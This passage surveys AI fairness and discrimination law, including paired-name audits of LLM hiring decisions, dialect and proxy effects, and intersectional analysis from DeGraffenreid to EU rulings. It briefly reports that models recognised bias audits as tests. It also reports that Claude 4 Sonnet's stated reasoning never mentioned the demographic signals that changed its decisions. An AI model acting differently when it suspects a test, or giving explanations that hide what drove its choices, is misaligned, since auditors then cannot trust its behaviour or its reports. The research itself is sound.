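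The main reply is that the better alternative is often illegal. A 1991 amendment to Title VII bans different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even when an employer wants to help a disadvantaged group. An employer therefore has to choose between a training-only model and an unadjusted one, and may reasonably accept some reordering to reduce a large disparity. Lipton and colleagues list the advantages of thresholds without considering these legal limits. They also acknowledge that their proof assumes complete knowledge of how the data arose. If past labels understate women's ability, there is no particular reason to think a ranking that follows those labels is correct.

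Developers can also reduce the problem by removing obviously irrelevant inputs, such as hair length, before training. This is harder with an input like an applicant's field of study, which may be both relevant and a proxy for a protected trait.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found evidence that real networks reconstruct protected attributes. They used a penalty like the one above to train networks to classify photographs of celebrities, for example by whether the person was smiling. In 71 of the 72 combinations of prediction and protected attribute they tested, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover from the network's internal calculations. The trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case, a simple probe recovered gender with 98% accuracy.

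Lohaus and colleagues also identified people who would have received a favourable decision if their apparent gender had been different, and concluded that such models are likely to be unlawful in many US settings. However, gender is unusually easy to infer from photographs. With weak proxies, as in the admissions data, reordering within groups is the more likely problem. They do not expect the same result from methods that remove information about the protected attribute, such as adversarial training, but those methods usually lose more accuracy.

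### Choosing by group results

A lender can avoid the penalty by training its candidate models without regard to sex and comparing results by sex only when it chooses among them. That choice could itself be challenged. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far companies may use protected attributes to reduce disparities.

Suppose the lender replaces Model A with Model B because B approves more women, and men's selection rate falls from 70% to 60%. A man whom Model B rejects but Model A would have approved could argue that the lender chose B partly because it approves fewer men. That reason resembles the discriminatory purpose described in *Feeney*.

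The lender could reply that Model B would also refuse a woman with the same record, that changing one applicant's sex would not have changed its choice of model, and that nobody was entitled to Model A. The two models are equally accurate, so if the lender had picked B by tossing a coin, the man would have had no complaint. Lipton and colleagues compare training-only methods to designing a fair test in advance, which they consider consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. A similar argument would apply here, but it does not resolve the constitutional objection to decisions that take race into account.

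The lender's position is weaker if Model B is less accurate, or if B scores applicants higher for a trait only because women are more likely to have it. The lender could check for the second problem by testing whether each input helps predict repayment among women and among men separately. Hair length, for example, would not help predict repayment within either group.

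## Testing language models with matched pairs

The scoring models discussed so far take a fixed list of inputs, which an analyst can delete or change one at a time. Some employers now use language models instead. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, called prompts. An employer can paste a résumé into a prompt and ask whether to interview the applicant. The prompt may not state the applicant's sex or race, but their name, school, dialect or choice of words can reveal both.

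Nobody can list every such clue in advance, and the same model may give a different answer if the employer rewords the prompt. Researchers therefore rely mostly on paired tests, in which they submit two cases that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute and compare the decisions. This resembles the flip test, except that the researcher changes a signal, such as a name, rather than the attribute itself.

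### From employers to models

Economists first used paired tests on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or distinctively white names. The white-coded names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points, a figure adjusted for the employer and the type of job. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that race and sex explained nearly all of the variation in contact rates among 76 first names. This suggests that employers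 responded to the race and sex a name signalled rather than to the particular name.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Only discordant pairs, in which the model accepts one résumé and rejects the other, show which name it favours. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, made the same decision on both résumés in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It called back only the white-coded applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

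If the model had no preference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs that favour each group. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If a model has no preference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured the white-coded name in 1,099 pairs and the Black-coded name in 1,183, which gives a statistic of 3.0.

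The test treats the pairs as independent. If an auditor uses several pairs for the same job, the job may affect all of them in the same way, so the auditor should also calculate a margin of error that treats each job as one unit. Gao and colleagues did so, and their main conclusions did not change.

### Fourteen models compared

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. For the gender test, they compared 48,048 pairs of men and women with names typical of the same race.

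In the table, a positive gap favours white-coded or male-coded names, a negative gap favours Black-coded or female-coded names, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. The callback rates come from the race test.

| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
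| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
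| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white-coded or male-coded names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

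Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias through changes in the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it, and GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the comparison. They also report that models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women, but this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and about zero without that model.

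The gaps are also hard to compare across models, because a model that calls back nearly everyone leaves little room for a gap. If each model in effect scored applicants on a bell curve and called back those above a threshold, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points at a callback rate of 91% would correspond to a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in the scores. Llama-3.1-8B's larger gap, at a callback rate of 42%, would correspond to only 0.08 standard deviations.

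A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions in about 12% of pairs, but almost as often in one direction as in the other. Some of these changes may be unrelated to race, since any change of name, or running the model again, might alter a borderline decision. Comparing two white-coded names would show how common such changes are.

The audit used one prompt and only entry-level jobs. The researchers gave the models the employer, job title, location and date, but no job description. They also switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers, and tested no model released after April 2026.

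A later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the average callback gap was 0.2 points in favour of white-coded names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points in their favour to 0.2 points in favour of Black-coded names. This is good evidence against a large name effect in hiring, but the test used only 12 basic résumés.

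### When realistic prompts bring bias back

A model that passes a simple test may fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models short hiring prompts that warned against discrimination, and found almost no racial gap. They then kept the warning and added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

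The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in the main results were about 12 points, and all favoured Black or female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal did, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer that reads such explanations to check for discrimination could therefore miss it.

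Telling a model to be fair may not help either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and résumés. All five favoured women even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They found the direction in which the average activations differed between Black-coded and white-coded cases, and did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers do not have if they use a commercial model over the internet.

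### Jobs and wording

In earlier models, too, the gaps between groups varied with the job and the applicant's qualifications. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts contained no résumé and did not specify the outcome. Several models accepted white applicants more often than Hispanic ones. Averaged over all prompts, each model's acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by less than 4 percentage points, but some gaps were larger for particular jobs or qualifications. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, women generally did better than men. When it described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", white men tended to do best, and one model accepted 53% of them but 43% of white women. For secretarial jobs, GPT-3.5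 accepted men less often than women, with rates from 21.5% for white men to 30% for Hispanic women.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models rate men and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When the advertisements used competitive language, women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. With cooperative language, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. Women's advantage in cooperative jobs was therefore larger than their disadvantage in competitive ones, although the paper describes the result as a penalty for women in competitive jobs.

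The results for race have a similar pattern. When advertisements emphasised equal opportunity, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. When they used phrases like "seamless cultural fit", the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. The second wording lowered Black candidates' scores much more than white candidates' scores, which left the two averages nearly equal. The prompts stated each candidate's race or gender directly, so the results may not apply to résumés that only hint at it.

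### Why audits disagree

One reason is that audits test models on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in the callback test, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated salaries $899 higher for male versions of the same résumés. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar contrast in models from 2024 and earlier. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women, but most offered them less pay. An employer that tested only interview decisions would miss the pay gap.

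Audits also differ in what they change. In the main test by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in descriptive words as well as names and pronouns. One candidate was Mr Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional, and the other was Mrs Emily Walker, an "understanding" one. When the researchers gave both versions the same description, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert with fairness training. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

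The answer format can create a disparity that does not otherwise exist. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and one comparison produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs.

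Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. However, the models also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore added applications of varying quality, which the models described as a fairness test only 2% of the time. These rankings showed no significant racial effect, although the candidate listed first had a small advantage.

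Some apparent disparities are noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report a mistake in their earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two runs on the same case. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But even without bias, the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. After correcting the comparison, they found only a small effect in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest.

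### Dialect

Names are only one signal of race, and a model may respond differently to others. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared how models judged people who wrote in African American English and in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) explains that models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback. Keita and colleagues report that the models also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

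These results are from older models, but they show why testing names alone is not enough. Training might teach a model to treat Black-coded names favourably without changing how it responds to dialect. One possible cause is a lack of dialect examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also reports that reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training, often give text in this dialect lower scores than other text.

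*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model directly compares texts in the two dialects. The study measured which stereotypes the models associated with each text, but not how much this affects real decisions. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the risk is probably greater in chat interviews, recorded answers and messages to a lender.

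### Traits that survive anonymisation

An employer can remove names from résumés, but the remaining text may still reveal a protected attribute. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real but anonymous job-seeker profiles. They combined each profile with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. They then removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms.

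A simple classifier could still tell which résumés had been written for men and which for women. Its AUC was 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The most revealing word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*. The researchers had changed this to the neutral "Fach-mann/-frau", but the choice between the two neutral terms still revealed gender. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58.

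The models had each person's name when writing the résumé, so this leak came from the writing model, not the applicants. Applicants who use a language model could reduce the risk by leaving their name out of the prompt. The study does not show how much gender information people's own writing contains.

Chen and Xiao tested whether models could infer an applicant's ethnic background from a different source, the activities and interests section of a résumé. They wrote résumés for Australian jobs that contained no names and listed only English as a language. Nine models classified each applicant as Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, or as undeterminable. Accuracy was 100% when the text included explicit clues and ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model, when the clues were subtle.

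These are measures of proxy capacity, and a model may not use what it can infer. Chen and Xiao detected no effect on shortlisting, but most of the models shortlisted everyone and so could show no disparity. On a 100-point suitability scale, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points. Karvonen and Marks did find an effect on decisions when a résumé without a name mentioned an alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Some of this might reflect other differences between the colleges, but editing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap.

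### What a name test can show

A paired test mainly provides evidence about disparate treatment. If changing only a name reliably changes a decision, the name is a but-for cause of that decision in the tested system. This does not prove that race or sex was the reason, because names also signal social class. When Morla and colleagues checked which races and classes models associated with the names in their study, the class associations closely followed the racial ones. A test of the model also cannot show the intent that US law requires, whichever group the model favours.

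The test provides much less evidence about disparate impact, because it deliberately removes the differences between real applicants. Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone with a career break and accepts half of the other applicants, whatever their names. If 20% of men and 45% of women have had a career break, the model will select 40% of men and 27.5% of women, which is an impact ratio of 0.69. A name test would find no gap, because both résumés in each pair would have the same career history.

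A significant name effect can make little difference to selection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white-coded names gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku called back about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, but an employer with different applicants or a different prompt might get a different result.

An employer can learn more by running paired tests on its own system, with its real prompt, threshold and résumés. To measure disparate impact, it also needs the selection rates of its actual applicants, including the effect of any decisions staff make after seeing the model's answer.

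## Why single-trait averages miss intersectional discrimination

Most audits compare applicants' selection rates by sex and then by race. A federal court also considered sex and race separately in the 1970s, when five Black women sued General Motors.

### The layoffs at General Motors

The Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) describes hiring at GM's St. Louis assembly plant. Before 1970, the plant employed some women to make car seats and upholstery, but none was Black. The only Black woman at the plant was a janitor. GM blamed state laws that limited women's working hours and kept them away from moving machinery. It began to disregard those laws in May 1970, and by the end of 1973 it had hired 154 Black women for production work, 137 of them in 1973.

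In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first, so every Black woman in production lost her job. The five women argued that this neutral rule carried forward GM's earlier refusal to hire Black women. Emma DeGraffenreid, for example, started work in June 1973 but said she would have applied in 1965 if GM had not discriminated.

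In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the federal trial court in eastern Missouri considered sex and race separately. It saw no past sex discrimination that the layoffs could perpetuate, because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, though those women were white. The court suggested that the plaintiffs join their race claim to another case against GM, but that case did not end up considering the seniority system.

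The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women. It thought combining race and sex would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. It also feared an endless number of new protected groups, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court did not entirely accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the decision on other grounds after two new Supreme Court rulings on seniority systems.

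### Crenshaw's analysis

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used this case to introduce the idea of intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that the trial court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched that of one of those groups.

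Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), a Black woman said her employer had passed her over for promotion because of her race and sex. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of the first-level supervisory jobs, and Black women never held more than 2.2%. The court doubted that she could represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore had to rely on figures for Black women alone, rather than figures for all women or all Black workers. The court noted that promoting two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level.

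In *Payne v. Travenol* (1982), the court refused to let Black women represent Black men because it found that the two groups had conflicting interests. The women proved extensive racial discrimination at the plant, but the men received no share of the remedy.

One court had treated Black women as too similar to other women to have their own claim, while the others considered them too different to represent anyone else. Crenshaw argues that Black women's experiences of discrimination can be both similar to and different from those of other groups. She compares discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where cars can hit someone from one direction or from several at once. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or a kind directed only at Black women.

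Crenshaw also points out that courts readily hear claims by white men, which depend on both race and sex too. An employer that disfavours white men but treats white women and Black men well does not discriminate against all white people or all men. Yet Crenshaw found no court that had rejected a white man's claim for combining race and sex.

Changing one trait at a time, as in a flip test, can miss discrimination based on a combination of traits. Suppose an employer hires only white men. If we change only a rejected Black woman's race, the employer still rejects her because she is a woman. If we change only her sex, it still rejects her because she is Black. Under a strict but-for test, neither trait counts as a cause of her rejection, even though the employer held both against her. An analyst should therefore also change both traits at once by comparing her with a white man. A lawyer could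 argue that each trait was at least a motivating factor.

### Equal averages, unequal subgroups

Suppose 400 people apply to an employer, 100 from each of four subgroups, and its model selects 160 of them.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Selection rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% |
| Selection rate for both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

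The impact ratio is 1 for both sex and race, so the employer would pass any audit that checks one attribute at a time. But its model selects Black women and white men at a third of the rate of Black men and white women. An auditor who compared only men with women and Black applicants with white applicants would miss this disparity even with more data.

If the four subgroups are the same size and an auditor knows only that the average selection rates for women, men, Black people and white people are all 40%, Black women's rate could be anything from 0% to 80%. White men's rate must equal Black women's, and the rates for Black men and white women must each be 80% minus that rate.

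A flip test on this model could also mislead. If the model uses race and sex directly, changing a Black woman's sex raises her chance of selection from 20% to 60%, and so does changing her race. Changing both leaves it at 20%. But if the analyst changes every applicant's sex and averages the results, the gains and losses cancel to zero.

### Disadvantages that add up

Single-attribute averages can understate the harm even if the disadvantages a model attaches to race and sex simply add together. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers in each subgroup. Being a woman lowers the selection rate by 10 percentage points for both races, and being Black lowers it by 10 points for both sexes. The averages by race and by sex each show a 10-point gap, but the selection rate for Black women is 20 points below that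 for white men.

Women's average selection rate is 45% and men's is 55%, an impact ratio of 0.82. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.82. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.67.

Two disadvantages interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the four-subgroup example, being a woman lowers a Black applicant's chances by 40 points and raises a white applicant's by the same amount. When the effect reverses direction like this, every way of measuring it shows an interaction.

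In less extreme cases, the answer can depend on whether the analyst compares differences or ratios. Suppose an employer selects 80% of white men, 60% of white women and 50% of Black men. Among white applicants, women's selection rate is 20 percentage points below men's, a ratio of 0.75. The table shows the same comparison among Black applicants for three possible selection rates for Black women.

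| Black women's selection rate | Points below Black men's rate | Share of Black men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 0.60 |
| 34% | 16 | 0.68 |
| 37.5% | 12.5 | 0.75 |

If Black women's rate is 30%, the differences show no interaction, because women of both races lose 20 points, but the ratios suggest that being a woman does more harm to Black applicants. At 37.5%, the ratios show no interaction, but the differences suggest that Black women lose less than white women do. At 34%, the ratios suggest that being a woman does more harm to Black applicants, while the differences suggest that it does less.

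Ratios of selection rates and ratios of refusal rates can lead to different conclusions. If the selection rate for Black women is 34%, the employer refuses them 1.3 times as often as Black men, but it refuses white women twice as often as white men. Judged by refusals, being a woman now seems to harm white applicants more than Black applicants.

Both measures are valid. Differences show how many people lose an interview, while ratios correspond to the four-fifths rule. But an auditor who reports only whether race and sex "interact" leaves out what the employer most needs to know, which is that Black women have the lowest selection rate in all three rows. The auditor should publish all four subgroup rates and say which scale any claim about interaction uses.

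### Faces

The best-known evidence of intersectional bias in machine learning comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The usual test datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one balanced by gender and skin type, classifying skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

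The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An unbalanced dataset could easily have hidden this gap. If 86.2% of the people in a dataset have lighter skin and half of the rest are women, a 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women adds only 2.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

According to Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, the disparities between subgroups were larger than the sum of the separate disparities for gender and skin tone. This comparison uses differences, and ratios might not show the same interaction. The systems made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so ratios to that group's error rate would be very large.

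IBM, Microsoft and Megvii all released new versions of the audited products within seven months of the audit. By August 2018, error rates had fallen most for darker-skinned women, the subgroup that the audit had singled out. Their error rate fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 to 8.3 points overall.

### Résumé scores

Race and sex can also interact when language models score job applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each résumé a name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and chose its experience, education and skills at random, so average qualifications should be nearly equal across the four groups.

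| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| All women compared with all men | +0.45 |
| All Black applicants compared with all white applicants | −0.07 |
| Black men compared with white men | −0.30 |
| Black women compared with white women | +0.16 |

The overall racial gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level, because the model scored Black men lower and Black women higher than their white counterparts, and these differences largely cancelled out. White women scored 0.22 points above white men, and Black men scored 0.30 below them. Black women scored 0.38 points above white men, although adding the two separate effects would have put them 0.08 below.

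The sample was large enough to measure these small effects precisely. An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the résumés, and Black women's advantage over white men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of them.

The practical effect was modest. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar white men, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. With equal numbers in each subgroup, the lowest impact ratio would be about 0.91, for Black men compared with Black women.

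An, Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b for the version in *PNAS Nexus* (2025). VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The article suggests that developers may have overcorrected for some biases while introducing others, but the experiment did not test this.

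All five models are now old, and none of the newer models in the callback audit by Gao and colleagues significantly favoured white-coded names. But the audit's racial gaps combine pairs of men with pairs of women, so a gap near zero could still hide opposite effects for the two sexes.

The result for women was different in a résumé-ranking study described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Three language models ranked about 550 résumés by their similarity to job descriptions, and the researchers gave each résumé 80 names. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, according to HR Dive. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Both studies found a disadvantage for Black men, but an employer could not infer from either one how its own system would treat Black women.

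### Results that change with the model and the job

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 versions of eight AI services, choosing free tools that a manager might try. The résumés came from a strong candidate for finance director, a reasonable candidate for human resources (HR) manager and a weak candidate for a senior job in fraud prevention. Webster changed only the name and email address, then compared each rating with the same model's rating of a résumé without a name. The table shows some of the average differences on a 100-point scale.

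| Model and job | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HR | −6.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud prevention | −20.8 | −18.8 | −8.3 | −21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HR | +2.0 | −6.4 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3, HR | −2.3 | −3.8 | −2.4 | −6.3 |
| Grok 3, HR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rated white men lowest for the HR job, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated Black men lowest. For the fraud-prevention job, Flash rated every group much lower than the résumé without a name, but it lowered white women's ratings least. The shared penalty comes from adding any name, so only the differences between groups could be evidence of discrimination by race or sex.

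The subgroup results are based on few trials. Webster used three names for each combination of race and sex and submitted each résumé three times, which should give nine ratings per subgroup for each job and model, but the degrees of freedom reported for some tests imply eighteen. With only three names, a model's reaction to one of them could look like a reaction to the whole subgroup.

Webster highlights two statistically significant interactions between race and gender, both in Gemini models rating candidates for the HR job. With 13 models and three jobs, 39 such tests are possible, and about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Some comparisons with the nameless résumé, including Mistral's penalty for white men, passed a stricter test that corrected for 18 comparisons per model. These are better evidence that names affected ratings, but they do not directly test whether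 race and gender interact.

Grok 3's zeros do not show that it was fair. It treated the subgroups equally at least partly because it barely distinguished between applicants. For the HR job, it gave 92 points to both the HR and fraud-prevention candidates, and 89 to the finance candidate.

### How the law treats combined claims

US appeals courts soon moved away from the trial court's position in *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), another appeals court used the same reasoning in the case of an Asian woman who had applied for a job at a law school. The trial court in *Lam* had relied partly on the school's favourable treatment of an Asian man and a white woman, but the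 appeals court said that this could not rule out discrimination against Asian women.

Courts have since extended the idea beyond race and sex. *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020) concerned women over 40 who lost their jobs at a casino. The appeals court held that older women can bring a claim under Title VII that combines sex and age, although the statute does not cover age on its own. It relied partly on *Bostock*'s focus on individuals. The court revived the women's disparate-impact claim but upheld the dismissal of their disparate-treatment claim under Title VII because they had not alleged enough facts. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on a claim that combines race and sex.

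The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a retired lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition there.

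The Court found no unlawful discrimination based on sexual orientation alone or on age alone. It accepted that discrimination can have several grounds, but held that combining two grounds does not create a new category of discrimination when neither ground establishes discrimination by itself. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott, had argued that the combined disadvantage could be unlawful.

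Under *Parris*, the Black women in the four-subgroup example would probably struggle to prove indirect discrimination, because the averages for race and for sex show no disadvantage. They would have a stronger claim of direct discrimination if the model used sex as an input, because each could compare herself with a Black man.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive (2023) goes further on pay by expressly recognising intersectional discrimination, which it defines as discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, age or disability. It does not cover other decisions, such as hiring or lending, or combinations that leave out sex. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

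The directive also does not require employers to collect data on any attribute other than sex. A company could therefore publish its pay gap between men and women without having figures for women from a particular ethnic minority. In the UK, the unused section of the *Equality Act* would allow claims based on two characteristics, but not three.

### The objection that subgroups never end

The trial court's worry about permutations and combinations has a mathematical basis. With two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability, there are 80 combinations of all four traits. Including broader groups, such as disabled women of any race or age, raises the total to 269. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilła, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible protected subgroups in US Census data at up to 5,772,124,799, many times the country's population, so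 most of them must be empty.

Researchers can also add traits that the law often leaves out. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested race combined with socioeconomic status as well as with gender. If auditors keep dividing groups, they eventually reach individuals, and selection rates become meaningless.

Some judges have limited the number of traits a claim can combine. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court accepted claims that combine two protected traits but no more, because it feared that Title VII would become unworkable. The rule is clear, but the limit of two is arbitrary, and a model that penalised only disabled Black women could escape it.

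The objection is weaker against an individual claim than against an audit. A Black woman who sues asks the court to examine how the employer treated Black women, not every possible subgroup, and she still has to prove that the treatment was discriminatory. A Black man could sue on the same terms, so allowing her claim does not give her the greater rights that the court in *DeGraffenreid* feared.

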